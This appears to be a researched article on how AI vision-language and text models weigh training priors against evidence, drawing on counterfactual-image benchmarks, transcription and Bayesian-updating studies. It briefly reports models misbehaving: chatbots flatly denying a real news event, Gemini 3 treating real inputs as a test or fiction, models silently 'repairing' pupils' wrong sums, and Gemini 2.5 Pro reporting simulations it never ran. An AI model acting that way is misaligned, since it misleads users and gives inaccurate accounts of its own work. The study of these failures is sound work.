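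Training may also have made the model prone to treating real inputs as tests or fiction. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a case in which Gemini 3 was asked to edit a newsletter about recent events. According to the summary of its reasoning, the model treated the factual newsletter as a fictional scenario set in 2025. A model that does this could dismiss almost any evidence of the date as part of the test or story.

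A more serious case followed in January 2026, when the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, a journalist at *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity also denied it and said the claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Claude and Google's chatbot answered correctly, as Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*.

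The training data for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024, so they could not have included the capture whether or not it happened. The absence of any mention was therefore not evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of one). The event was still improbable in advance, but the user's question was evidence for it. Suppose the prior probability was 1 in 10,000, and that people would be 1,000 times as likely to ask about the capture if it had happened. The odds would then be about 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9%. That is too low for the chatbot to believe the story, but it could have run a search and should not have flatly denied something that likely.

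*Wired* called the denials expected behaviour for models with old training data, but CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) attributes them mainly to how the system decides when to search. Two days after the capture, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center put the same question to ChatGPT, which searched the web and answered correctly. Chatbots don't search for every question because searching costs money and takes time. Perplexity said its system had flagged the question as likely fraud, which may have led it to spend less computation on the answer.

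A model's prior about current events becomes less reliable with every month after training ends, while its prior about the boiling point of water does not. A system that treats both alike will tend to skip searching on questions about current events, where it most needs to search.

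## Interpreting scores on counterfactual-image benchmarks

Most counterfactual-image benchmarks rely on facts that don't change, such as how many legs a dog has, so outdated training data can't explain the low scores. Telling poor vision apart from misplaced trust in a prior requires examining how each benchmark works.

### How VLMBias arrived at 17%

VLMBias, which Vo and colleagues released in 2025 and presented at ICLR 2026, contains 1,392 images in seven groups. The five-legged dogs belong to the animal group. Image generators edited the animals and the logos on cars and shoes, and code drew the flags, chess sets, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. Most changes are small, such as an extra stripe on a flag or a missing row on a Sudoku board. Every picture appears at three sizes, so the 273 animal images show only 91 different animals.

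The researchers tested five leading models of the time: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They first used 66 unaltered images to check that the models knew the usual facts, and every model answered every question correctly. On the benchmark, average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of the answers matched the usual fact.

| Group | Accuracy | Answers matching the expectation |
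|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Game boards | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Logos | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Flags | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Patterned grids | 22.4% | 43.5% |
| Chess pieces | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Optical illusions | 50.9% | 49.1% |

The overall average combines very different tests. The illusion questions have yes/no answers and half of the illusions are unaltered, so guessing would score about 50%. Without that group, the average is 11.4%. The grids don't test world knowledge, because the researchers invented them. One cell breaks the pattern of its neighbours, and a model that reports the number that fits the pattern is relying on the rest of the picture, not on a fact from training. The animals, logos, flags and game boards matter most for the argument about priors, and accuracy on each was below 10%.

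### The effects of backgrounds and longer reasoning

Vo and colleagues suspected that the backgrounds helped the models recognise a familiar subject and so prompted the usual answer. When they removed the backgrounds, for instance by cutting an animal out of its scene, average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%. The share of usual answers fell much further, from 75.70% to 35.12%, while other wrong answers grew from about 7% to 27% of the total. Removing the backgrounds therefore made the models less likely to give the usual number, but they often miscounted instead.

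Longer reasoning had a less certain effect. On a subset of the questions, the accuracy of models that reason before answering rose to about 40% as they used more words, then declined. The researchers call the decline overthinking. But the models chose how long to reason on each question, so they may have reasoned longest on the hardest ones. On 36.1% of the questions, o3 did not reason at all.

*CounterCount* offers a better comparison because it tests four models with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning raised accuracy on altered images by only 3.8 percentage points on average.

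In the ChatGPT interface, o4-mini could crop and enlarge a picture, but it did so for fewer than a third of the questions. It was right about 52% of the time when it used these tools and 25% overall. The model chose when to use them, so some of that difference may come from which questions it used them on rather than from the tools themselves.

### Newer benchmarks and newer models

Some VLMBias questions involve counts too large for models to manage even without a misleading prior. *CounterCount* addresses this weakness by using mostly small counts. It has 554 pairs of pictures that differ in a single feature, such as the number of ears on a rabbit, and models choose from four options. On the altered pictures, 49.5% of the answers were correct, 39.1% gave the usual count and 11.4% gave another wrong number. If the models had merely been bad at counting, their errors would have been spread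 more evenly across the wrong options.

PriVE-Bench, the benchmark in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, goes beyond counting to include missing body parts, altered fashion logos, household objects in the wrong colour and brain scans. Each altered scan has the tumour region from one type of MRI image pasted into another type of image of the same patient, and a model has to notice the mismatch. The main prompts draw attention to the usual fact before asking the question, so the scores measure how well a model resists a push towards its prior. They may understate how well it does with a neutral question.

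ViLP is the benchmark by Luo and colleagues that includes the question about the tallest animal. Vo and colleagues list the best model score on it as 70.0%, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, well below the human score. They also object to some of its questions, including one that asks which animal in the picture stores fat in its humps, where the picture shows a horse with humps. A reader could reasonably deny that this is still a horse.

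Most pictures in counterfactual-image benchmarks show things that do not exist. In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) built ViSiP-Bench from scenes that are rare but possible, such as water that appears to flow upwards in a magic show. They also measured each model's prior, instead of assuming it, by asking the model every question without the picture, and they dropped the questions it got right. They found that models could answer more than 15% of the questions in older benchmarks correctly without any image, through luck, badly worded questions or an unusual prior.

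| Benchmark | Who answered | Ordinary images | Altered or unusual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLMBias | Average of five models | 100% | 17.1% |
| VLMBias | GPT-5 | – | 30.7% |
| PriVE-Bench | Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% |
| PriVE-Bench | GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% |
| *CounterCount* | Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| *CounterCount* | Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| *CounterCount* | Gemma-4-31B | – | 64.6% |
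| *CounterCount* | People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| ViSiP-Bench | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 65.9% |
| ViSiP-Bench | GPT-5.5 | – | 69.9% |

Scores on different benchmarks are not comparable, so the move from 17% to 50% or 70% does not measure progress. On VLMBias itself, the best score by a commercial model answering without tools rose from 20.3% for o4-mini to 30.7% for GPT-5 in 2025. More than half of that gain came from chess pieces, on which GPT-5 scored 84.7%, compared with 4.8% on animals. Three open models trained to point at objects scored higher overall, at 33 to 38%.

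Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, still scored 49 points lower on altered images than on ordinary ones in *CounterCount*, and two much smaller open models did better on the altered ones. *CounterCount* turned reasoning off, and the two commercial models it tested, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, are not the strongest their developers now offer. The gap was therefore still wide in mid-2026 for models answering without reasoning. The best models of late 2026 may have narrowed it further, especially when they can reason and zoom in.

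Model size has mixed effects on these scores, although researchers have suggested that larger models do worse. On VLMBias, the bigger of two Pixtral models did worse, giving the expected answer 72% of the time, compared with 59% for the smaller one. But in *CounterCount*, accuracy on altered images rose with size in every family except Gemma-3. Ma and colleagues conclude that scale does not solve the problem, though their averages mostly improve with size. InternVL3.5 kept its prior answer 52% of the time at two billion parameters and 30% at 38 billion.

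### The case for answering "four"

The Hacker News defence of the models, that the test does not match real use, is stronger than it may sound because people also make mistakes on ordinary pictures. Vo and colleagues showed 28 people pictures of animals for one second each, and the participants miscounted the legs in 3 of 140 ordinary ones. At that rate, people would make about 2,100 mistakes in 100,000 ordinary photographs. A model that always gave the usual number of legs would make none, and if one altered animal turned up among them, it would miss only that one. It would therefore be far more accurate in use than people, even though it would score zero on the altered pictures and people scored 83%.

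People also rely on their expectations when they have little time to look. With 0.2 seconds to view each altered animal, participants answered correctly about half the time and gave the usual number 34% of the time. With two seconds, they answered correctly 94% of the time and gave the usual number 5% of the time.

| Viewing time | Correct on altered animals | Answers giving the usual number |
|---|---|---|
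| 0.2 seconds | 50% | 34% |
| 0.5 seconds | 70% | 18% |
| 1 second | 83% | 14% |
| 2 seconds | 94% | 5% |

Even these figures may be higher than people would score if they answered casually. The participants read the question before each picture appeared, and half of their pictures showed altered animals. Bruner and Postman's students recognised odd playing cards faster once they had seen one, and these participants may likewise have got better at spotting altered animals. The 97.5% for people in *CounterCount* is also higher than a typical person would score, because it comes from a majority vote among 25 people for each picture. Both studies show that the pictures are readable, but not what someone would say about a single five-legged dog without warning.

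The defence works best for animals. It is weaker for chess, because boards with missing pieces are common and a model that always reported a full set would often be wrong in practice. GPT-5's much better score on chess pieces is consistent with a weaker prior about them, although chess diagrams are also easier to read than photographs. Logos fall in between, because counterfeit goods exist and someone who asks about a logo may suspect a fake.

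ViSiP-Bench addresses part of the defence by using scenes that could occur. In 26% of the conflicts, GPT-5.5 still gave the same answer as it did without the picture, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 30%, so physical impossibility can't be the whole explanation. But Ma and colleagues chose the scenes because they were unusual, and used image generators when they could not find enough photographs. Such scenes are far more common in the benchmark than in everyday use, so the argument from frequency still applies.

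However, under the earlier assumptions about ordinary photographs, "five" becomes the better answer once a model misreads fewer than about 1 in 105,000 four-legged animals. A side view of a dog on a lawn may well be that easy to read. Whether the models were right to say "four" therefore depends on how good their evidence was, which the scores alone do not show.

### Whether the evidence was weak or unused

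Clear pictures rule out ambiguity as an excuse, but a vision encoder may still lose details that people see easily.

The classifier that recovered the leg count with 95.26% accuracy took a vision encoder's output as its input. Vo and colleagues ran it on LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model that was not among the five in the main test, and it only had to distinguish four-legged mammals from five-legged ones. Its accuracy fell slightly, to 91.24% at the entry to the language model and 89.08% at the last layer. The complete model was right 49.71% of the time, no better than chance, because it nearly always answered "four".

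Information about the legs evidently reached the last layer of that model without affecting its answer. In a test where half of the animals have five legs, this is a clear failure to use available evidence, though the same evidence would be too weak to settle how many legs an animal has in an ordinary photograph. The classifier may also have relied partly on editing traces unrelated to legs, since the five-legged animals had presumably gone through an extra round of editing.

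Small models that point to what they count provide separate evidence that machines can read the pictures. Moondream-2B, which marks each object's position and then counts the marks, scored 74.4% on the altered animals. Molmo-72B scored 90.1% when it pointed and 48.9% overall. These models have different vision encoders from the commercial ones, but the commercial models are far larger and can probably extract similar information.

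Other results suggest that vision or counting is weak. Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini two labelled examples and a hint that the animal had an unusual number of legs. The model then gave the usual number only 13% of the time, but only 8% of its answers were correct. The other 79% were different wrong numbers. If the model had counted correctly but let its prior override the count, the hint should have led it to the correct answer. GPT-4.1 answered 61% correctly with the same help, although the hint also makes guessing easier, since one extra leg is the obvious alternative.

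The five models also did poorly at comparing two pictures. When shown an ordinary animal beside its altered version, they reported a difference in the number of legs only 12% of the time. A strong prior about how many legs dogs have could explain this if a model recalls a leg count for each picture and then compares the counts. A failure to detect the extra leg would explain the result equally well.

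*CounterCount* increased the attention that 14 open models gave to the parts being counted, such as ears or wheels. This adds no new visual information, so any improvement must come from evidence that the model had underused. Accuracy on altered pictures rose by 3.3 points. Even this modest gain is a generous estimate, because the study marked the relevant regions for the models and chose the best of 12 settings for each model. Blurring everything except the counted parts, which makes the subject harder to recognise, added 4.3 points.

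The models wrongly gave the usual count 64 to 67% of the time when an edit removed a part, compared with 22 to 36% when it added one. Some of this difference is reasonable. A photograph in which a dog seems to have three legs usually shows a normal dog with one leg out of sight, while few ordinary scenes look like a cat with three tails. The researchers had checked that the edited area was fully visible, but a model has to work that out from the picture.

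In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, enlarging the relevant region of the image helped some models but not others. Zooming in raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by 11.8 points, and cropping raised GPT-5's by 4.5, but both views lowered accuracy for five of the six open models. If small details had been the main obstacle, magnifying them should have helped more widely. Zooming in also lowered average accuracy on counting by 3.1 points.

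### What worked examples change

Worked examples had a much larger effect. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* tested prompts with up to 32 pictures and their correct answers placed before the test picture. The tasks covered animals' leg counts and colours, the shapes of traffic signs, the directions objects face and objects' relative positions. With 16 examples, the accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, rose by 27.2 points on altered images and by 2.9 points on ordinary ones. A 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on altered images and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones.

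Sixteen pictures are too few to teach a model to see, so the gain suggests that the model already had much of the visual ability it needed. Vo and colleagues had found that giving o4-mini examples helped little. The later study attributes this to their using only two examples, with too little variety in the answers.

However, besides prompting the model to look carefully, the examples gave it evidence that altered images were common, since half of the examples showed such images wherever possible. A reader who started with a prior of 1 in 100,000 and then saw eight altered pictures out of sixteen should raise that probability enormously. The improvement shows that the model can use the evidence when the context calls for it, but not that it was wrong to prefer its prior before it had any reason to expect altered pictures.

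The small average effect on ordinary images also hides a cost in counting. There, the largest model gained 29.4 points on altered animals but lost 6.3 on ordinary ones. If x is the share of altered animals among the pictures a system receives, the examples improve its accuracy only when

29.4x > 6.3(1 − x)

or when x is above about 18%. A service that receives almost nothing but normal animals would do better without them. For colour and shape, the same model improved on both kinds of image, so no such trade-off arises.

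A second experiment in the study avoids this complication because it gives the model no hint that odd animals are common. The researchers identified the parts of a model's internal image data that encoded the animal's identity, such as "peacock", and hid them from the model as it answered. Gemma-4 31B's accuracy in counting legs rose from 40.9% to 58.8%, and was lower than this when they hid the same number of unrelated parts. The most natural explanation is that the model had usable evidence about the legs, but recognising the animal overrode that evidence.

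Examples were less useful for animals with four or five legs than for those with fewer. They also did not reliably help the models count 8 to 16 plain shapes, where no prior about animals could interfere. Prior override therefore explains many errors, but poor counting accounts for some of the low scores on leg counting. A remedy that only makes the models rely more on the image would not fix those errors.

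### Copying a sum that is wrong

The mismatch defence does not help a system used to find mistakes. Suppose a pupil writes 37 × 9 = 533 and a teacher uses a VLM to transcribe the page. If the model writes 333, the correct product, the teacher cannot tell from the transcript that the pupil made a mistake.

In *DiploMat*, Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026) measured how often this happens. They assembled false sums from recordings of people's pen strokes, so they knew which digits each picture contained. Each false sum differed from a true one in a single digit. They call it a repair when a model transcribes the false sum as the true one.

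Some repairs happen by chance, because a model that often mistakes 5 for 3 will sometimes correct a sum by accident. To allow for this, they measured how often each model confused each pair of digits when a triangle replaced the arithmetic sign and left nothing to calculate. For a given misreading, the chance that it produces exactly the true sum is

q = (chance of reading every digit as in the true sum) / (1 − chance of reading every digit as written)

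Suppose a model reads each digit correctly 99% of the time and reads a 5 as a 3 in 0.5% of cases. For the pupil's sum, which has six digits, q is (0.005 × 0.99⁵) / (1 − 0.99⁶), or about 8%. Adding up q over all the misreadings that keep the form of the sum gives the expected number of accidental repairs.

On 300 new sums, each read three times, nine of ten open models made clearly more repairs than would be expected from their ordinary confusions. Qwen3.5-4B made 72, against an expected 3.7. Among commercial models, GPT-6 Luna made 31 against an expected 4.0, and Claude Opus 5.5 made 11 against 1.6. GPT-6.1 Sol made 10 against 2.9, too few to be sure of an effect. Repairs were a small share of all readings, from about 1% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 8% for Qwen3.5-4B. But if 200 of 1,000 homework answers were wrong, each of the ten open models would silently correct between 2 and 16 of them.

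When asked only for the digit in a given position, the models mostly reported what was written, even from exactly the same pixels. When asked for the digit and then the whole sum in one reply, one model gave the written digit and then replaced it in the sum in 13.7% of cases. About half of the repairs involved digits that the same model had read correctly in all three attempts without the arithmetic. An ideal observer combining blurry evidence with a prior would make repairs mainly where the writing was unclear, so this pattern is better evidence that the models underuse their vision than the results on five-legged dogs. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama do not rule out that the model combines visual evidence with a prior in some such way only while writing the sum.

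Their central point is that the task determines whether the model should use the arithmetic. They argue that it should when asked for the correct product, but not when asked what the pupil wrote. Someone restoring a damaged account book may want the intended figure, so a correction could be right there, provided that the system marks it as one.

For transcription, ignoring the arithmetic completely is slightly too strict, because pupils usually get their sums right. Suppose 80% of them write 333 and 1% write 533, so the prior odds favour 333 by 80 to 1. If the writing is clear and the model would mistake a 3 for a 5 only once in 1,000 times, a reading of "5" has a likelihood ratio of about 990, and the odds are about 12 to 1 that the pupil wrote 533. If the digit is smudged and the ratio is only 19, the pupil is about four times as likely to have written 333 as 533. A faithful transcriber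 can use the arithmetic as evidence of what the pupil wrote, but should never change a clear digit because the sum is wrong. If a digit is smudged, flagging the doubt is safer than silently choosing a reading, since a hidden correction defeats the purpose of marking.

Telling the models to copy the sum exactly, even if it was wrong, reduced repairs in all ten open models, but six still made clearly more repairs than expected. Cropping each symbol and having the model read it alone removed the arithmetic and brought six models below the researchers' threshold. But it also reduced exact transcription of correct sums by at least 24 points wherever the researchers could compare the two, which confirms that context has some value.

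### A checklist for reading a score

- Decide what the correct answer should describe. It may be the picture, the object in the world, the writer's marks or the writer's intention, and the benchmark may have chosen differently from the planned use.
- Find the score on matching ordinary images. Without it, a low score could reflect an inability to do the task at all.
- Separate expected answers from other errors. A remedy that only converts one into the other has not improved the model's vision.
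- Look at the groups behind the average, and at what guessing would score in each. A yes/no question and an open count should not contribute to the same headline without comment.
- Ask each question without the image. If the model already gives the benchmark's answer, or has no firm expectation, the question does not test prior override in that model.
- Read the exact prompt. A reminder of the usual fact, a warning about edited images or a set of worked examples can change the score without any change in the model's eyesight.
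- Check the human comparison. Viewing time, majority voting and practice with altered images all affect it.
- Note the model's version and settings, including reasoning, tools and image size, before applying the score to a current product.
- Recalculate the result for the expected mix of cases. If a share r of the inputs is unusual, accuracy in use is (1 − r) × ordinary accuracy + r × accuracy on unusual inputs. With Claude Sonnet 5's scores on *CounterCount*, that gives 96.4% when 1% of the pictures are unusual and 92.0% when 10% are. If missing an unusual case is especially costly, report the two accuracies separately as well.
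- Test any remedy on ordinary inputs too, with enough of them to detect a small loss. When unusual cases are rare, a small loss on the ordinary ones can outweigh a large gain on the rest.

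## Measuring how much weight a model gives to priors and to evidence

A developer can separate how well a model reads its input from how much it trusts what it has read by lowering the quality of the input in steps and recording how the model's preference changes. For a question with two candidate answers, the procedure is:

1. Ask the question without any evidence. The log-odds that the model gives one answer over the other are its prior.
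2. Ask again with each source alone, such as a document or an image. The change in log-odds from step 1 is the evidence that the model takes from that source.
3. Ask with all the sources together.
4. Degrade each source by increasing amounts, for instance by blurring the image or replacing words in the document, and repeat steps 2 and 3.

Open models provide the probability of each possible next word, so a developer can read the log-odds directly. With a closed model, the developer can ask the same question many times and count the answers, or ask the model to state a probability.

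### Text against images

Barua and colleagues followed this procedure with 2,765 questions and four small open VLMs. Each question came with an image and a short passage that supported different answers. In one example, the photograph shows a clear blue sky, but the passage describes it as overcast and grey. They used six levels of blur on the image and replaced 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the passage's words with random ones, which gave 36 combinations for each question.

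Their formula for the model's preference is

s = β_T·e_T + β_V·e_V + π₀

- s is the log-odds of the passage's answer over the image's answer when the model has both sources. A positive value favours the passage.
- π₀ is the same log-odds when the model has only the question, which is its prior.
- e_T is the evidence from the text: the log-odds with the passage alone, minus π₀.
- e_V is the evidence from the image, calculated in the same way. It is usually negative, because the image favours the other answer.
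- β_T and β_V are the weights that the model gives to the text and the image when it has both.

If both weights are 1, this is Bayes' rule for two independent sources. The logarithms are natural, so adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

The results for Qwen3.5-4B on everyday photographs show how much the weights matter. With undamaged inputs, the passage alone moved the log-odds by an average of 6.13 towards its answer, and the image alone moved them by 3.01 the other way. The average prior was −0.15. With weights of 1, s would be 6.13 − 3.01 − 0.15 = 2.97, a 95% preference for the passage's answer. With the fitted weights of 0.43 for text and 0.76 for images, s is only about 0.2, a 55% preference.

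Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on cases where at most one source was degraded, then used them to predict the model's preference on new questions where both sources were degraded. The formula explained 80 to 86% of the variation in s (measured by R²) for three of the models and 69% for Gemma3-4B.

Simpler rules fit worse. Using only the more decisive source lowered R² by 0.22 to 0.35, so the models seem to blend the two sources. Fixing both weights at 1 lowered R² by 0.14 to 0.32. Letting the weight on one source depend on the strength of the other raised R² by at most 0.001.

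The old weights also predicted the models' preferences almost as well as new ones when the researchers damaged the inputs in other ways, by blacking out pixels and rewriting the passages to give vaguer support. But the weights differed between models and between sets of questions, so a developer would have to measure them on the kind of material the system will handle.

### What a weight other than one means

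A weight below 1 means a source moves the model's answer less when the model has both sources than when it has only that one. The weights for the four models ranged from 0.43 to 0.93.

These low weights don't show that the models undervalue their evidence. Random noise in the measurements of e_T and e_V pulls the fitted weights towards zero. When Barua and colleagues fitted averages over many questions instead of single questions, several of the weights rose to about 1. A low weight can also be correct. If a model is overconfident when it has only one source, giving that source less than full weight brings the model closer to the right answer. Sources with correlated errors, such as copied news reports, should also get less than full weight.

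The ratio of the two weights is a better sign of bias towards one source. For Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, the weight on text was 0.56 to 0.68 times the weight on images, and fitting averages gave a similar result. The other two models weighted the sources about equally or slightly favoured text, though some of these differences depended on the fitting method.

Even models that favoured images often chose the passage's answer, because the passages supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence on average. Passages state their answers outright, whereas images have to be interpreted. A model can therefore follow the text most of the time while giving more weight to images, so following the text isn't proof of the "blind faith in text" that earlier researchers attributed to VLMs. A developer who only counted how often the model chose each source's answer might try to make it give images more weight,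 when it needs to get better at interpreting them.

The formula assumes that the prior has a weight of 1. When Barua and colleagues let this weight vary, it stayed close to 1 for three of the models but was between 0.53 and 0.66 for Qwen3.5-4B. That model gave its prior less influence than Bayes' rule implies, whereas people usually conclude from altered images that models give their priors too much influence.

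These log-odds come from the probabilities of two fixed answers, and a model may choose differently after reasoning. When the models reasoned first, their choices agreed with the sign of s in 75 to 82% of the cases where the choice didn't depend on the order of the options.

### Images against the model's own prior

Barua and colleagues varied the evidence but not the prior. Vankadaru and DuTell studied the kind of conflict found in the leg-counting benchmarks. With only one source, steps 1 and 2 of the procedure can't separate the strength of the evidence from its weight, because the evidence is whatever change the image produces. They therefore used the image's clarity as an outside measure of its quality.

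The 2,320 conflicts came from four sources. In one conflict, the image shows a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. A conflict counted for a model only if the model preferred the expected answer without the image. The main results come from a set of 500 conflicts, of which about 400 counted for each model. With undamaged images, the eleven open models gave the answer that matched the image in 64 to 82% of the conflicts that counted.

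Vankadaru and DuTell then blurred the images or added noise, and fitted the formula

log-odds that the image wins = a × log(clarity) − b × (strength of the prior) + c

For blur, clarity is 1 / (1 + σ²), where σ is the width of the blur in pixels. The strength of the prior is how strongly the model prefers the expected answer when it has no image, relative to the average conflict. The fitted weights a and b measure how much each matters, and c is a constant.

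Both weights were clearly positive for ten of the eleven models. For Gemma-3-12B, the weight on the prior was too uncertain to rule out zero. The two effects had no detectable interaction, so blur reduced the log-odds by about the same amount whether the prior was weak or strong. In the tests that controlled image size most carefully, the strongest blur cut the image's win rate by 20 to 48 percentage points at every level of prior strength.

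The models therefore rely more on their priors when the image is poor or the prior is strong, as they should. But clarity and prior strength together explained only 3 to 10% of the variation between conflicts. Given one conflict in which the model followed the image and one in which it didn't, the formula would correctly tell them apart 60 to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer could use the formula to find groups of risky cases, but not to predict a single answer.

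This is far below the 69 to 86% that Barua and colleagues explained, mainly because the two studies measured different things. Barua and colleagues measured how much evidence each model took from each image. The other study used the blur setting, which is the same for an image with a large, obvious eagle and one with a small eagle that is hard to recognize.

### Why the blur must match the model's input size

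Many VLMs shrink an image before processing it. Three of the eleven models reduce every image to 224 or 336 pixels on a side. If a tester applies a 2-pixel blur to an image 2,000 pixels wide and the model shrinks it to 336, the blur becomes about a third of a pixel wide, so the model receives an almost sharp image.

Vankadaru and DuTell found this problem. When they blurred the full-size images, the weight on clarity for these three models was close to zero (−0.01 to 0.07). When they resized the images before blurring them, it rose to between 0.31 and 0.33. Anyone who overlooked the resizing would have concluded that the models give no weight to image quality.

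### What happens inside the models

Vankadaru and DuTell also edited parts of the images. Blurring only the object that contradicted the prior, such as the eagle, clearly weakened the preference for the image's answer. Greying an equal area elsewhere had almost no effect. When they restored only that object in a heavily blurred picture, the image's win rate rose by 10 to 35 points.

When the image was already clear, sharpening the object or raising its contrast did not increase the image's win rate on any of the nine models tested, and cropping the image to the object lowered the rate on eight. Preprocessing may therefore help when an image is unclear, but it is unlikely to stop a model from overriding a clear one.

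To trace the evidence inside the models, the researchers ran each one on a colour image and a greyscale copy, then swapped parts of the internal states between the two runs. Information about the object moved from the positions that hold the image to the position that produces the answer, 53 to 74% of the way through the model's layers. In most models, a small group of attention heads (components that move information between positions) then wrote it into the answer.

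In seven of the eight model designs, switching off 20 of these heads reversed 4 to 25% of the decisions that had followed the image. Amplifying them made the models follow the image in 12 to 33% of the cases where they had followed the prior. But on a second set of pictures, amplifying these heads worked better than amplifying random ones in only five of nine models, and it also reversed too many of the decisions that had followed the image.

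The models used the same route when the image agreed with the prior, so there seems to be no separate mechanism for conflicts that a developer could switch off. Vankadaru and DuTell tested a crude correction on natural photographs, adjusting the internal states of three models using the answer each had given without the image. Accuracy rose on photographs that contradicted that answer but fell on photographs that agreed with it, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

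### Changing a stated base rate

With text, a developer can state the prior in the prompt and vary it directly. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. He told them in some prompts that 20% of the texts came from an AI, and in others that 80% did. He tested each model before and after post-training, the training that turns a text-predicting model into an assistant.

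Changing the stated share from 20% to 80% changes the prior odds of AI authorship from 1:4 to 4:1. An ideal observer who believed the statement would multiply the odds by 16 for every text, a shift of 2.77 in natural log-odds. Before post-training, the models shifted by only 0.18 to 1.40, a factor of 1.2 to 4. After post-training, five of the six shifted by 3.67 to 10.93, a factor of 39 to about 56,000, while OLMo 3 Think still shifted less than the ideal observer would.

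Laubrock offers the factor of 16 as a reference point, not a rule that every sensible judge must follow. Doubt about the stated share would justify a smaller shift. A larger shift is harder to defend, even for a model that is bad at judging texts. A model that could not distinguish human from AI writing at all should report the stated share, 20% or 80%, and its odds would still change by a factor of 16.

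Part of the excess may be general overconfidence, because the post-trained models also responded to differences between the texts with more extreme log-odds. The shift also depended on wording, and for the post-trained Gemma 3 4B it fell from a factor of about 42,000 to about 270 when the prompt mentioned the human share first. A developer who plans to state a base rate should therefore test the exact sentence with at least two different rates.

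Telling a model the base rate should move its criterion for answering "AI" without changing its sensitivity (d′), which is its ability to tell the texts apart. The results roughly matched this prediction. Raising the stated share of AI texts moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons and never moved it the other way. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both rates. Sensitivity changed by an average of 0.14, in no consistent direction.

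### How training changed the use of evidence

The models had poor sensitivity. Many ranked the texts no better than chance, and some ranked human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. Yet simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states separated the texts well, much as a classifier recovered leg counts from a VLM. Post-training made the models' answers less sensitive on average.

Laubrock tested whether training examples could set the direction of such judgments by fine-tuning one model, OLMo 2 7B, on 20,000 ordinary conversations. In some runs he added about 2,000 judgments of German news articles, with either correct or random labels. The table converts his average d′ scores into the chance that the model would rate a randomly chosen AI text as more AI-like than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing would give 50%.

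| Texts in the test | No added judgments | Random labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New articles like those in training | 42% | 54% | 99.9% |
| Local newspaper | 48% | 48% | 94% |
| Textbook summaries | 47% | 51% | 84% |
| Short chat messages | 51% | 44% | 34% |

Correct labels on news helped the model with newspapers and textbooks but made it worse than chance on chat messages. Features that marked AI writing in the news were more typical of people in the chats. A cue's likelihood ratio depends on the population, just as a base rate does, so a model that learns to use evidence correctly in one setting can misread it in another.

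In another set of runs, the labels followed a stereotype that formal writing comes from AI. Compared with random labels, these labels improved the answers on textbook summaries, where the AI texts were more formal. They seemed to make the answers worse on newspaper articles, where the AI texts were less formal, but the difference was too small to be sure.

The added judgments show that a small amount of training can change how a model uses its evidence. The training study doesn't explain why the official post-training had lowered sensitivity, since fine-tuning on the 20,000 conversations alone did not reproduce that decline. It also did not test whether the added judgments changed how the model used a stated base rate.

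### Checking stated probabilities against Bayes' rule

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) compared models' stated probabilities with exact calculations. In their main test, a model had to identify a protein from experimental results. They invented the proteins so that the model could not have learned the answer in training, and gave it the prior and the probability of each result. A program calculated the correct posterior from the same information.

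Without reasoning, all five open models in this test departed substantially from Bayes' rule after only a few experiments. They also chose their own experiments, and they ended up giving the true protein a probability more than 30 points lower than an ideal Bayesian agent did. The newer models often picked the most likely protein but gave it too high or too low a probability.

Reasoning closed most of the gap. The three models that could reason came very close to the correct posterior when the problem had an exact solution, and one of them, Gemma-4-31B, matched the ideal agent throughout. On a harder version that needed simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro often reported results from simulations it had never run. Once it could execute code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the right posterior. A developer who needs accurate updates should let the model reason and calculate, and should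 not assume that it weighs evidence the same way when it answers quickly.

Filbry and colleagues also found that the probabilities a model gave in separate conversations often contradicted one another, for instance by adding up to more than 100%. This happened in over half of the scenarios for almost every model and rule they tested, but much less often when the model gave all the probabilities in one conversation. Someone who asks for a prior in one chat and a posterior in another may therefore mistake this inconsistency for a bad update.

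*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller test, using the claim that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. GPT-4o's prior for the claim was 0.96. After the model was given 25 facts that supported the claim and 25 that contradicted it, its probability fell to 0.51. The paper concludes that the model abandoned its prior and relied entirely on the context.

That is right if the facts on each side were equally strong, because they would then cancel out and the probability should have stayed at 0.96. But an even mix is not always neutral. Suppose a random fact would support the claim 70% of the time if it were true and 50% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio for 25 facts of each kind would be

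(0.7 × 0.3)²⁵ / (0.5 × 0.5)²⁵ = 0.84²⁵ ≈ 1/78

and the probability should fall from 0.96 to about 0.24. On those assumptions, GPT-4o moved too little. The test covers only one claim and one older model, and it doesn't establish what GPT-4o should have taken each fact to be worth.

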